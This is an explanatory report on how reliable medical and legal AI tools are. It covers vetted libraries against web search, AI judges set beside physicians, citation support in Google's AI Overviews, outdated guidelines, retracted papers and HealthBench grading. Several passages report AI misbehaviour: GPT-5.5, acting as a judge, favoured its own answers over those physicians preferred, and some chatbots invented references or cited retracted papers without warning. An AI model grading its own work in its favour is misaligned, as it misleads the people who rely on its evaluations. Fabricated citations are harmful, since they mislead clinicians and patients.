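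Neither study tested whether a vetted library helps. The general models could search the web in both, so the researchers compared whole products that differed in underlying model, library, ranking and layout. OpenEvidence might have won in Feng and colleagues' study because of its journals, or because its designers know how doctors like to read. Together, the results suggest that general models with web search and specialised clinical tools are close enough that the choice of questions and grading method can decide the winner. They don't support the idea that restricting a model to approved sources reliably improves its answers, or the idea that specialisation is worthless. In a third comparison, NOHARM, clinical tools made fewer severe errors than general models.

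OpenEvidence has since changed its product. Bruce (2026) reports in *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* that the company released three new models in September and announced that one, Darwin, had scored 100% on MedQA. Two months earlier, its chief executive, Daniel Nadler, had told Palmer that the company would not give researchers access for multiple-choice tests because some models have memorised the answers.

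### AI judges and physicians

Feng and colleagues also used the three general models to judge the same pairs of answers that the physicians judged. The models' rankings usually matched the physicians' on which system was best, but often differed on the order of the rest.

The researchers measured this with Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings pair by pair. It is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Identical rankings score 1, reversed rankings −1 and unrelated ones about 0. Four systems make six pairs, so the five dimensions make 30.

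| AI judge | Average tau | Pairs in the physicians' order |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.467 | 22 of 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.267 | 19 of 30 |
| Panel of all three | −0.067 | 14 of 30 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.200 | 12 of 30 |

Guessing would get about 15 pairs right. GPT-5.5 did worse largely because it favoured its own answers, especially on accuracy and clinical usefulness, while the physicians ranked those answers last. Combining the judges did not fix this. The models also reported larger margins than the physicians did.

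With only four systems, two of them nearly level on accuracy, a few close calls can change tau substantially. Feng and colleagues also gave the judges a short instruction and minimal time to reason, so fuller instructions and more time might improve the grading. More specific criteria probably would too. In the Chinese benchmark, where each medical criterion was linked to a passage in a source, automated grading agreed closely with the majority of three physicians, though less closely on how well an answer applied the evidence. Feng and colleagues' result is still a reason to put little weight on Vishwanath and colleagues' HealthBench scores, which came from a panel of AI judges, and more on the judgments of their twelve physicians.

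### The trials that could settle it

To find out whether a vetted library improves answers, researchers would need to vary only the library. They could give one model each question three times, once with the vetted library, once with the open web and once with no documents. The questions should come in equal numbers from doctors who use OpenEvidence, doctors who use general chatbots and doctors who use neither. Specialists who take no money from vendors would then grade the answers without knowing which condition produced them. This experiment would take weeks, and the main obstacle is that companies control access to their libraries.

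Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher whom Spichak interviewed, said there is not enough evidence to claim that any of these systems improves patient outcomes. The most convincing evidence would come from a large trial that randomly assigned clinics to use a clinical tool, a general model or their usual references, and then counted medication errors, readmissions and deaths. If 2% of patients suffered a serious medication error and a better tool lowered this to 1.6%, researchers would need about 17,000 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. In practice they would need more, because patients at the same clinic tend to receive similar care.

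Jonathan Chen, a Stanford physician who worked on NOHARM, told Palmer that the technology changes faster than such trials can finish. Nadler would rather compare health systems that have adopted different tools. That would be quicker, but hospitals that choose one tool may differ from the others in staffing, money and patients, and researchers would have to separate those effects from the tool's. A randomised trial that runs for a year and lets each vendor update its product would at least answer the question a hospital faces when it chooses a supplier.

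### Citations and accuracy in Google's AI Overviews

A good citation is useful to a reader if it signals a good answer. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues tested whether it does in *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), using Google's AI Overviews, which take their sources from the open web. In September 2026 they sent Google 3,611 health questions from HealthBench, and Overviews appeared for 96.4% of them.

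The overviews cited only 44.4% of the pages in Google's top five ordinary results. Compared with the ordinary results, they cited commercial health publishers such as WebMD more often and academic and government sites less often. Their sources did slightly worse on four of six credibility measures, such as whether a page discloses its funding.

The larger problem was that the cited pages often did not support the text. Agnoli and colleagues used a classifier to check 12,175 cited statements against the pages they cited. After correcting for the classifier's strictness, they estimated that the pages supported 56.7% of the statements, with a plausible range from 45% to 69%. In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor about a child who had bumped their head. The overview advised keeping the child awake, which none of the cited pages recommended. In addition, a fifth of all the statements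 in the overviews were factual claims with no citation.

An AI judge then graded the overviews against rubrics written by physicians. They earned 54.2% of the available points for accuracy and 21.6% for completeness. Where a physician had named a specific false or harmful claim to avoid, 22.2% of the overviews made one.

Support for the statements had practically no relation to the quality of the answers. Its correlation with the combined score for accuracy and completeness was 0.01, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Overviews with no citations scored 40.4% on average, and those with citations 39.2%. The credibility of the sources also mattered little. Its correlation with the combined score was 0.10 under one set of criteria and −0.05 under the other.

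Agnoli and colleagues offer three possible reasons. The web pages may be out of date or wrong, so following them faithfully does not help. The model may write mainly from what it learned in training. Or it may write the answer first, then look for matching citations. Their data cannot distinguish between these reasons. That would require comparing the same model's answers with and without retrieval.

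Measurement error may also partly explain the missing correlation. The classifier agreed with human coders on only 81% of statements, and such noise pushes any correlation towards zero. Among shorter questions, which are more like ordinary searches, the correlation rose to 0.06, still very weak. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), a study of skin conditions, reports a similar result for a different system. The model was right on 89.6% of questions where it cited more than five passages and 86.4% of the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

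These results show that readers should not treat a respectable link as evidence for the sentence beside it. Nobody had vetted the pages that Google's model could draw on, so the results do not show that vetting is pointless. People most need to check answers to high-risk questions, but 17.6% of overviews on those questions cited nothing, compared with 6.4% on low-risk ones.

### Legal research tools

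Law seems well suited to a vetted library because its sources are official texts, publishers have catalogued them for more than a century, and anyone can check whether a case exists. Legal publishers therefore advertised their first AI research tools as avoiding the invented cases that had embarrassed lawyers who used ChatGPT.

Giving an AI a legal library to search reduces hallucinations but leaves many, according to *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024). The study put just over 200 questions to Lexis+ AI and to two Thomson Reuters tools, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. It counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or cited a source that did not support it. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on about 17% of the questions and Westlaw's tool on about 33%, compared with 43% for GPT-4 without a legal library.

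Some errors came from genuine documents. Asked about the constitutional standard for abortion restrictions, Lexis+ AI gave the "undue burden" test from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, a 1992 decision that the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. *Casey* belongs in any law library, but a tool that retrieves it also needs to retrieve the later decision and recognise that it takes precedence. In another case, the researchers asked why Justice Ginsburg had dissented from the ruling that legalised same-sex marriage. She had joined the majority, but Ask Practical Law AI accepted the false premise and added further errors.

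Those results are out of date because the products and the models behind them have changed. In October 2025, the testing company Vals AI compared three newer legal tools (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) with a group of lawyers and with ChatGPT using web search. The four AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. On accuracy, ChatGPT was about level with the legal tools, at roughly 80%. The legal tools scored higher on the authority of their cited sources. Similarly, OpenEvidence's largest margin in Feng and colleagues' main analysis was for source quality. The Vals AI test did not include Lexis or Westlaw, so it does not show how much they have improved since 2024.

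## Keeping advice up to date

Superseded medical guidance can cause a model to give wrong answers, just as the overruled abortion decision did with Lexis+ AI. Medical guidance also goes out of date faster, since some cancer guidelines change several times a year.

### Why knowledge fades before the cutoff date

A model's training text ends at a cutoff date. Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, found that models' knowledge of medical guidance declines gradually rather than stopping abruptly at that date. Developers therefore can't just warn users about guidance issued after the cutoff, because a model may also be missing some issued before it.

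The researchers collected clinical guidelines from a public archive and grouped together successive versions from the same organisation on the same topic. Language models then picked out recommendations that had changed and turned them into the 721 multiple-choice questions in TempoMed-Bench. Each question describes a situation, names a guideline and its year, and offers the current recommendation, an outdated one, two plausible wrong answers and "I do not know".

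In one question, a Korean woman has a body mass index (BMI) of 24.2, a large waist, diabetes and a fatty liver. Under the Korean Society for the Study of Obesity's 2022 guideline, she is not obese because her BMI is below 25. Under the 2024 guideline, a doctor can confirm excess fat from her waist measurement and diagnose clinical obesity.

GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 70.7% of the time and the outdated one 15.1%. It chose one of the other two wrong answers only 2.9% of the time, so most of its wrong choices had once been right. Across models, accuracy fell roughly in a straight line as the guidelines became more recent, with no sudden drop at the cutoff date.

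Guan and colleagues suggest that older guidance appears more often in the training text. Other papers, textbooks and patient leaflets have had more than a decade to repeat a 2012 guideline, while one issued three months before the training cutoff may appear only a few times. Under Mohri and colleagues' assumption, a model trained on 900 documents with the old recommendation and 100 with the new one would give the new one 10% of the time. But nobody counted how often each guideline appeared in the training text, so the explanation is still a guess.

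The researchers also asked about the older guideline while keeping the same answer options, and accuracy fell to between a quarter and just over half of its previous level. This result is harder to explain by repetition, because if models knew older guidance best, these questions should have been easy.

Part of the reason may be that current recommendations sound more thorough than superseded ones. In a sample question about radiotherapy checklists, the current recommendation is the longest and most thorough option. A model that picked the most thorough answer each time would do well on current guidance and badly on superseded guidance. If many questions have this flaw, GPT-5's 70.7% overstates its knowledge.

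The models also did poorly at identifying when guidance changed. For each year from 2000 to 2026, Guan and colleagues asked them whether they agreed with an old and a new recommendation under the guideline in force that year. GPT-5 switched from the old recommendation to the new one at the right time in only 3.6% of cases.

### Adding a search tool

Search should fix much of this, since current guidelines are usually online. Guan and colleagues connected two models to ToolUniverse and Biomni, systems that let a model search medical databases. The change in accuracy ranged from −3.2 to +14.1 percentage points. The largest gain was on superseded guidance, which matters less than current guidance to a patient who needs advice today.

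| | Current guidance | Superseded guidance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 79.7% | 37.7% |
| GPT-5 with ToolUniverse | 85.3% | 51.9% |
| GPT-5 with Biomni | 76.6% | 43.6% |

GPT-5 alone scored higher here than in the main test, so the search results are comparable only with the first row of the table.

In one failure, the model was asked how doctors should follow up patients after treatment for a rare digestive tract tumour. It found the right Spanish guideline, but a web search also returned other documents, and it answered wrongly. The researchers blame conflicts between the sources. *DRNOISE* (2026), a test of AI research agents, supports that account. Agents often adopted a false conclusion from a single plausible document, even on tasks they had previously solved. An old guideline is very plausible because it was correct when it was written.

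### When the model has the new text in front of it

Finding the right version is only part of keeping advice up to date. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) gave models the relevant text so that they did not have to search for it. Their test, ChronoEvo, contains 1,709 changes to recommendations, which they drew from the guideline collection behind TempoMed-Bench. A model received the old recommendation and supporting passages from the new guideline, both dated, and had to write the updated recommendation.

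GPT-5 graded each answer on three criteria. An answer recognised the revision if it reflected the general direction of the change. It was clinically correct if it was consistent with the new recommendation. It fully incorporated the revision if it included every clinically important part, such as the dose, the eligible patients and the strength of the recommendation.

Suppose a guideline used to recommend a drug for all adults and now recommends it only for those under 75 with healthy kidneys. An answer that includes the age limit but omits the kidney requirement reflects only part of the revision, and could lead a doctor to give the drug to a patient with unhealthy kidneys.

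| | Recognised | Clinically correct | Fully incorporated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 94.0% | 83.0% | 63.2% |
| MedGemma-27B (medical) | 94.1% | 82.6% | 60.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% |

GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the 14 models in the study, left out or altered something important in more than a fifth of its answers. Moving from Qwen3-4B to Qwen3-32B, a model eight times larger, raised the rate of full incorporation by less than five percentage points. Medical training gave no clear advantage.

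The breakdown by kind of revision comes from Qwen3-4B, a small model. It did worst when new guidance replaced old guidance, recognising 94.5% of replacements but fully incorporating only 41.1%. It did best on removals, fully incorporating 72.0%. The differences across all 12 kinds of revision could be due to chance, but the difference between replacements and removals probably is not.

Answers most often included outdated advice when a guideline had changed the strength of a recommendation or the group of patients it covered. About 11% of answers on changes in strength still contained outdated content, compared with 3% when the guideline added something new. Changes in strength or patient group are easy to miss because most of the sentence stays the same. For example, "offer this drug" might become "consider this drug".

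Two surgeons then checked 300 answers without seeing the AI judge's verdicts. They found that 277 recognised the revision, 238 were clinically correct and 156 incorporated it fully. The sample contained extra cases of some kinds of revision, so these proportions do not describe the whole test. Of the 144 incomplete answers, 61 were clinically wrong, while the other 83 had omissions that did not make the advice wrong. Only one of the 156 complete answers was wrong. Completeness is therefore a strict standard, but a complete answer is very likely to be safe to follow, provided the guideline itself is right.

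Zeng and colleagues also told Qwen3-4B to put the new evidence ahead of the old recommendation. Clinical correctness rose from 80.2% to 82.6%, and the share of answers with outdated content fell from 5.9% to 4.3%. The share that included all of the new advice rose only from 58.5% to 59.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. It is unknown whether the instruction would help a stronger model.

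In practice, search errors would add to these failures. If a tool found the right version 90% of the time and the model fully incorporated it 78% of the time, about 70% of answers would be complete.

### A drug that left the guideline

In the pocket edition of its guideline on advanced bladder cancer, the European Association of Urology (EAU, 2024) advised doctors to consider sacituzumab govitecan, an antibody that carries a chemotherapy drug to tumour cells, for some patients whose cancer had progressed after earlier treatment. It rated the recommendation as weak. A year later, the EAU (2025) had dropped the drug and added another, trastuzumab deruxtecan, for tumours with large amounts of the protein HER2.

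Suppose an oncologist asks in late 2025 what the EAU recommends for a man whose cancer has progressed after enfortumab vedotin and pembrolizumab, the usual first treatments. These invented answers show three possible results:

| Answer | Content |
|---|---|
| Stale | Offer platinum-based chemotherapy, or erdafitinib if the tumour has a suitable FGFR gene change. Consider sacituzumab govitecan or a single chemotherapy drug. |
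| Mixed | Offer platinum-based chemotherapy, or erdafitinib if the tumour has a suitable FGFR gene change. Consider trastuzumab deruxtecan, which the EAU added in 2025, sacituzumab govitecan or a single chemotherapy drug. |
| Correct | Offer platinum-based chemotherapy, or erdafitinib if the tumour has a suitable FGFR gene change. Consider trastuzumab deruxtecan if the tumour scores 3+ on a HER2 test, or a single chemotherapy drug. The EAU removed sacituzumab govitecan in 2025. |

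The stale answer accurately summarizes the 2024 edition, so it would pass a citation check. The mixed answer is probably more dangerous, because mentioning a 2025 addition makes the whole list look current. It also leaves out the HER2 condition, so the oncologist might consider the new drug for a patient the recommendation does not cover.

A search tool could easily produce the outdated answer. The 2025 list of treatments does not mention sacituzumab govitecan, so if the oncologist asks about the drug by name, a similarity search will tend to rank the 2024 passage higher. We can learn little about this problem from Qwen3-4B's good score on removals, because Zeng and colleagues had already given the model the relevant evidence.

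EAU's *Muscle-invasive and Metastatic Bladder Cancer* (2025) does list the removal among its changes, and explains that the manufacturer had withdrawn the drug's US approval. The 2026 guideline adds that the manufacturer did so because a randomised trial had found that the drug did not significantly improve survival compared with chemotherapy.

A good answer should also include that result, because older evidence makes the drug look promising. *Overcoming resistance in advanced urothelial carcinoma* describes an earlier trial without a comparison group, in which tumours shrank in 28% of patients. Even in the later trial, tumours shrank in 23% of patients on the drug and 14% on chemotherapy. Both trials belong in a vetted library, but a model given only the earlier one could make a sincere-sounding case for a treatment the guideline no longer recommends.

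The EAU's 2025 list refers to the approval "for this product", but the manufacturer withdrew the approval only for urothelial cancer, the most common type of bladder cancer. Doctors still use the drug for some breast cancers, so a chatbot that copied the EAU's wording could needlessly alarm patients with those cancers.

### Training the new guidance in

Developers can also train a model on each revision so that it depends less on search. Huang, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models*, tested whether the form of the training questions matters. They selected current recommendations from American cancer guidelines that Qwen3-4B rejected, and turned each into training questions that contrasted it with the model's mistaken answer.

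The same material went into four formats: short-answer questions, fill-in-the-blank questions, questions with several correct options, and extended matching. In extended matching, several patient descriptions share one list of possible answers. The model has to work out why a treatment suits one patient but not a similar one, which is close to the skill it needs when a guideline changes only who should get a drug.

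The researchers tested the results by having the model determine the stage of the disease in 1,992 cancer cases. Extended matching raised accuracy from 57.6% to 64.8%, while the other formats reached between 61.5% and 62.7%. The small model came close to GPT-5.4, which scored 65.1% without special training, but still got the stage wrong in more than a third of cases.

Other ways of updating the model had worse side effects. Two retrieval methods raised staging accuracy to about 60%, but lowered the model's score on a general test of conversations with clinicians from 0.247 to below 0.2. Two methods that edit specific facts inside the model lowered the score to below 0.1. After extended matching, the score rose slightly, to 0.263. An update that corrects one recommendation can therefore damage many other answers, and a test limited to the new recommendation would miss this.

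Training also depends on good questions, and here a language model wrote them. Clinical reviewers checked a tenth of the questions in each round, and 94.8% of those sampled in the final round passed. If the unchecked questions were of similar quality, about one in 20 had a fault.

Tests go out of date too, which can lead developers to reject a better model. Huang and colleagues had experts compare the answers in an older benchmark, MedGUIDE, with the latest guidelines. The answers still matched for 92.2% of the liver cancer questions but only 43.8% of those on the most common type of lung cancer. On the lung cancer questions, every updated model scored lower than the original. Training with extended matching lowered the score from 32.7% to 23.2%, but raised accuracy on current lung cancer cases from 44.8% to 58.4%.

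### Answers that rely on retracted papers

When a journal retracts a paper, it withdraws the paper from the scientific record, usually because of serious errors or misconduct. The paper often stays online, and copies may remain in training data without the retraction notice.

Mike Thelwall, an information scientist at the University of Sheffield, and colleagues asked ChatGPT 30 times to assess each of 217 papers that journals had retracted or that had raised serious concerns. According to The Scientist's *ChatGPT Fails to Flag Retracted and Problematic Articles*, none of the 6,510 replies mentioned the retractions or concerns. The model might have had information about the retractions and not included it.

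In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) gave three open models without web access the titles and abstracts of 161 widely discussed papers and asked whether each had been retracted. Journals had retracted all of them at least nine months before the models' cutoff dates. The best model identified 18% as retracted and the worst 12%, and the reasons they gave were usually wrong. False alarms were rare, at about one in 1,000 answers about valid papers. A model's warning about a paper is therefore worth checking, but the absence of a warning is almost no evidence that the paper is still valid.

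Chatbots with web access do better but are still unreliable. *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* (Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues, 2026) tested nine free tools on 15 retracted papers, with five tasks per paper, such as giving an overview of the topic and explaining why the journal had retracted the paper. ChatGPT 5 completed all five tasks correctly for eight papers. SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus, which are marketed to researchers, did so for none. Each also included six to eight of the retracted papers in topic overviews without a warning.

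OpenEvidence got everything right for two of the 13 papers it could answer about, according to the accepted abstract by Labenbacher and colleagues. The grading was strict, with no credit for a tool that called a retracted paper "controversial", and the tests date from the summer of 2025. Even so, the results show that a specialised library can be worse than a general search if nobody keeps removing retracted papers from it.

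A chatbot that avoids retracted papers can still give unreliable answers. Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *AI misuse of retracted literature*, asked three chatbots which study had reached each of 93 conclusions, all from retracted stem cell papers. ChatGPT-4o used a retracted paper in 74 answers and pointed out the retraction in 46. DeepSeek used only one, but it invented references in 82 answers. The questions in effect asked for the retracted paper, so it was reasonable for a chatbot to use it, but it should have warned the reader.

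Developers do not need a model to remember retractions, because public databases list them. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) proposes a score that software can calculate from those lists:

score = 1 − (retracted papers cited as support without a warning / all citations that support a claim)

An answer with ten supporting citations, one of them an unflagged retracted paper, scores 0.9. Averages can be misleading. Retractions are rare, so a system that never checks for them may still score about 0.998 on ordinary topics. Developers should calculate the score separately for topics with many retractions.

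A lookup can't catch a retracted finding that the model repeats from its training without a citation. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) gives an example of an open model, OLMo 3, confidently repeating an invalidated claim. A lookup also can't catch a review article that relied on a retracted study but is not itself retracted, so an expert has to trace both kinds of case.

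### A maintenance procedure

These findings suggest a procedure that combines dated sources, withdrawal notices, a test for each revision and an expert responsible for each topic. Researchers have tested parts of it, but nobody has compared a chatbot maintained this way with one that is not.

Every document in the library needs a date, the name of the body that issued it and a status, such as in force, superseded or suspended. The date alone is not enough because the newest document may not be in force, as with the suspended vaccine schedule. The search tool should return only documents in force unless someone asks about the past, for example whether a doctor's decision in 2024 followed the guideline at the time. *DRNOISE* suggests this would reduce errors, though it did not test a library sorted this way. A status label also can't show whether official guidance is right, as with the CDC's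 page on autism.

To catch withdrawn papers, software can check every paper in the library against the retraction databases each night. Such a check is simple to build, but none of these studies measured a chatbot's answers before and after adding one. When a guideline body deletes a recommendation, a person should add a short dated notice to the library, such as "The EAU removed sacituzumab govitecan from its bladder cancer recommendations in 2025." A search for the drug would then find the notice as well as the old advice.

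The developer should also write new test questions for each revision. For the bladder cancer guideline, they could cover the patient above, a similar patient with a low HER2 score, and a treatment whose recommendation has not changed. The question about the unchanged treatment would check for the kind of damage that Huang and colleagues found after editing. The developer should run the same questions again whenever it switches to a new model.

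An AI judge can do the first round of grading. In Zeng and colleagues' study, GPT-5 agreed with the surgeons on full incorporation for 85% of answers, but it was more lenient, passing 57% of answers while they passed 52%. An expert should therefore read any answer where an omission could hurt someone. A short test is also weak evidence. If a chatbot passes 20 out of 20 independent questions, its true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence.

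This is the best-supported part of the procedure, since ChronoEvo shows that such questions expose failures a simple check for new information would miss. But Zeng and colleagues did not test whether a model stays accurate over months of real use.

Finally, someone has to notice when guidance changes. An expert responsible for a topic would follow the bodies that issue guidance on it, approve changes to the library and retire test questions whose answers are out of date. The workload varies a lot by topic. The EAU (2025) assesses new literature once a year, while the American lung cancer guideline goes through four to six versions a year, so an annual review would leave a lung cancer chatbot out of date for much of the year.

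The owner should also be able to switch off answers on a topic until an update is ready. No study has measured whether a named owner leads to fewer stale answers. A hospital could start by recording how many days pass between each revision and the chatbot's first fully correct answer about it.

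## Grading answers when the experts disagree

Someone has to grade an answer before anyone can call it fully correct, and qualified graders often disagree. This limits how precisely anyone can measure a chatbot's reliability, and makes a score hard to interpret without knowing who the graders were and what they were asked to judge.

### How HealthBench turns a reply into a score

The best-known example of expert grading is HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025. The company worked with 262 physicians to write rubrics for 5,000 realistic health conversations, some with members of the public and some with health professionals. The rubrics contain 48,562 distinct criteria. Each conversation ends with a message from the user, and the chatbot being tested writes the reply.

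The scoring is described by Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*. They work for a company that makes a medical assistant, but the method is OpenAI's. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, with negative points for harmful or misleading content. A grader decides which criteria the reply meets, and the score is

score = points for all criteria met / total of the positive points available

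In one example, a clinician writes about a haemophilia patient with a joint bleed that won't stop and falling blood pressure. The assistant's reply did as follows:

| Criterion | Points | Met | Earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to call for help in the first one or two sentences | +10 | No | 0 |
| Fails to tell the user to call for emergency help | −10 | Yes | −10 |
| Mentions giving fluids | +7 | Yes | +7 |
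| Gives a specific dose of clotting factor | +8 | No | 0 |

The total is −3 out of 25, which counts as zero. If the reply had opened by telling the clinician to call the intensive care team, it would have earned ten points and avoided the penalty, for a score of 17 out of 25, or 68%. The points therefore depend on a medical judgement about how much calling for help matters compared with the dose. Physicians who weighed the two differently would give the same reply a different score.

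Physicians cannot grade every new model by hand, so OpenAI has an AI judge, GPT-4.1, apply the rubrics. To check the judge, the company compared its verdicts with physicians' verdicts on 34 criteria that recur across conversations. The physicians gave 60,896 verdicts on 29,511 cases, each pairing one reply with one criterion.

OpenAI measured how closely the judge's verdicts matched the physicians' with a statistic called macro F1. The F1 for "met" combines the share of the judge's "met" verdicts that the physicians agreed with and the share of the physicians' "met" verdicts that the judge matched. Macro F1 averages this with the F1 for "not met", so a judge cannot score well by passing nearly everything. A perfect match scores 1. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709, and Agnoli and colleagues got 0.707 when they repeated the check for their study of Google's AI Overviews.

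*MeditronFO* (2026) reports the same check for an open model, Gemma-4-31B, used as the judge. Its agreement with individual physicians scored 0.698, slightly higher than the physicians' agreement with one another, which scored 0.672.

The physicians' verdicts cover only the general criteria, however, and 85% of the 41,180 criteria that Agnoli and colleagues used applied to a single conversation. A judge that is good at deciding whether a reply recommends emergency care could still be poor at deciding whether it gives the right dose of a particular drug. *MeditronFO* found that Gemma was more lenient than GPT-4.1 on the conversation-specific criteria. The difference between judges varied with the type of criterion, so no single correction can make their scores comparable.

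### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure of expert agreement is raw agreement, the share of cases in which two graders give the same verdict. It can be flattering, because two graders who pass most answers will often agree by luck. Suppose two physicians grade 100 answers:

| | Physician B: met | Physician B: not met |
|---|---|---|
| Physician A: met | 70 | 10 |
| Physician A: not met | 10 | 10 |

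They agree on 80 answers. But each passes 80% of the answers, so if they gave their verdicts at random in those proportions, they would both pass an answer 64% of the time and both fail it 4% of the time. They would agree on 68% by chance. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the graders fill:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

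Here kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38. If each physician had passed only half the answers, chance agreement would have been 50%, and the same 80% raw agreement would have given a kappa of 0.60.

Physicians in the HealthBench check passed 77% of what they graded and disagreed on 22.5% of cases. If every case had two graders, they would have agreed 77.5% of the time, compared with about 65% by chance. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, would then be about 0.36.

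Kappa can mislead too. If two physicians each fail two answers out of 100, with no overlap, they agree on 96 answers but have a kappa slightly below zero. It is best to report both kappa and percent agreement, along with the share of answers that passed.

### What divides the physicians

Borgohain and Mariathas investigated why HealthBench's physicians disagreed. Differences in personal strictness explained little of the disagreement, since the physician's identity accounted for only 2.4% of the variance in verdicts. Removing the votes of seven unusual graders lowered the disagreement rate by just 0.06 percentage points, so excluding the harshest and most lenient physicians would barely reduce it.

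The criteria explained another 15.8% of the variance, because some are harder to meet than others. The researchers call the remaining 81.8% the case-level residual. Their statistical model had no term for the quality of the reply, so the residual includes differences in quality that both physicians could see, as well as disagreement between them.

For yes-or-no verdicts like these, kappa gives a rough estimate of the share of the variance that two graders have in common, which is about 36% here. Subtracting the 15.8% attributed to the criteria leaves about 20% for differences in quality that both physicians recognised. Disagreement over particular replies, together with chance, would then account for about 60%.

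Some of that 60% may come from physicians disagreeing with themselves. No physician in the data graded the same case twice, so nobody can tell how much. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who re-examined borderline breast biopsies repeated their own diagnosis in only 53% of cases.

For some of the study's conversations, a separate group of physicians had recorded whether the question involved uncertainty and, if so, what kind.

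| Kind of uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Physicians split |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Genuine medical uncertainty only | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% |

Missing context or ambiguous wording multiplied the odds of a split among the experts by 2.55, where the odds are the number of split cases divided by the number of unanimous ones. Genuine medical uncertainty had no detectable effect. It multiplied the odds by 1.01, with a plausible range from 0.82 to 1.25.

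This is evidence against the common belief that graders disagree because the medicine is contested. Suppose a parent asks whether a baby can have the MMR vaccine early, but does not give the baby's age or mention a trip abroad. One physician might pass a reply that gives the usual age for the first dose, while another might fail it because babies who travel abroad are sometimes advised to have an extra early dose. They disagree about what the reply should have assumed, even though they agree about the vaccine. When the evidence is unsettled, they may easily agree that a good reply should say so.

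But the result does not show that experts agree on contested medical questions. A physician who thinks 7-OH is dangerous and one who thinks the danger is overstated could both pass a reply for expressing suitable uncertainty. They might disagree if the criterion were "warns that 7-OH is a dangerous opioid", but none of the 34 general criteria is that specific. Medical uncertainty also differs from a conflict of values, so we can infer little from the result about questions such as assisted dying.

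Missing context explains only about 3% of the variance in disagreement, and most of the rest is still unexplained. Medical specialty made little difference. The researchers also tried to predict where experts would disagree from the text of the conversation, reply and criterion, but their best method was only slightly better than guessing. Developers therefore can't yet use such methods to send only the divisive cases to extra graders.

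When test questions lack details, it seems better to leave them incomplete and specify in the grading criterion whether the chatbot should ask a question, make an assumption or cover both possibilities. Adding the details would probably reduce disagreement, but real users leave things out, and complete questions can't test whether a chatbot asks for the information it needs. Physicians disagreed most often, on 30% of cases, in the part of HealthBench that tests this skill.

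### The ceiling on agreement

Disagreement among physicians limits how well any AI judge can match them. Suppose every case has two graders, who split on 22.5% of cases, and a judge's verdict is compared with that of one grader chosen at random. A perfect judge matches the grader on all of the unanimous cases. On a split, one grader says "met" and the other "not met", so any verdict matches only half the time. The highest possible agreement is

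77.5% + (22.5% / 2) = 88.75%

No judge could do better on average, however much medicine it knew. The calculation fits HealthBench closely, since 94.1% of its cases had exactly two graders. The figure can't be compared with GPT-4.1's score of 0.709, which is a macro F1, a different measure.

The ceiling also helps explain how an AI judge can agree with physicians more often than they agree with one another. Two physicians agree 77.5% of the time, about 11 percentage points below the ceiling. A judge can exceed that rate by predicting what most physicians would say, without having better medical judgment than any of them.

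It is easier for a judge to agree with a panel's consensus than with an individual physician. If 70% of physicians would pass a reply, a judge that passes it agrees with a randomly chosen physician 70% of the time, with the majority of a random panel of five about 84% of the time, and with the majority of a panel of 25 about 98% of the time. The judge's verdict is the same in each case, but the figure rises because a majority vote discards the minority's verdicts. Researchers can raise it further by leaving out cases on which the panel split. With two graders per case, a perfect judge would then reach 100%.

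Reports on AI judges often give only their agreement with the majority of experts or only their agreement with individual experts, without comment. For example, the automated grader in the Chinese benchmark of clinical reasoning agreed closely with the majority of three physicians. GPT-4.1's agreement was measured against individual physicians, so comparing the two results does not show which judge is better.

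### Rubrics, comparisons and the spread of opinion

A rubric's main advantage is that it shows why a reply lost points. A developer who sees that replies keep omitting when to seek emergency care can write training examples that cover it. The weakness is that someone has to think of every criterion in advance. A reply gets no credit for an important point the physicians overlooked, and it may lose no points for an error they did not foresee.

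In a head-to-head comparison, graders choose the better of two answers, as the physicians did in Feng and colleagues' study of OpenEvidence. Graders can consider anything they notice, including qualities that are hard to list. But the better answer may still be bad, so the Islamic ethics project let its assessors mark both answers as failures. Longer answers also tend to win, and an AI judge can favour its own answers, as GPT-5.5 did when Feng and colleagues compared it with specialists.

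Graders can combine rubrics with comparisons between answers. The testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) uses both in AA-Briefcase, which tests models on long office projects. The test covers whether the work meets checkable requirements, how good the analysis is and how well the model presents it. For medical advice, graders could use a rubric to check doses and warning signs, and compare answers for clarity and tone.

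Both methods usually end in a single verdict, which discards the minority's view. A third option is to keep the spread of expert opinion. If six out of ten physicians pass a reply, it is recorded as 60%, and an AI judge has to predict that figure. Borgohain and Mariathas argue that this would separate replies that are wrong from replies that only a minority of physicians support. Developers could also report separate scores for cases where the experts agree and cases where they disagree.

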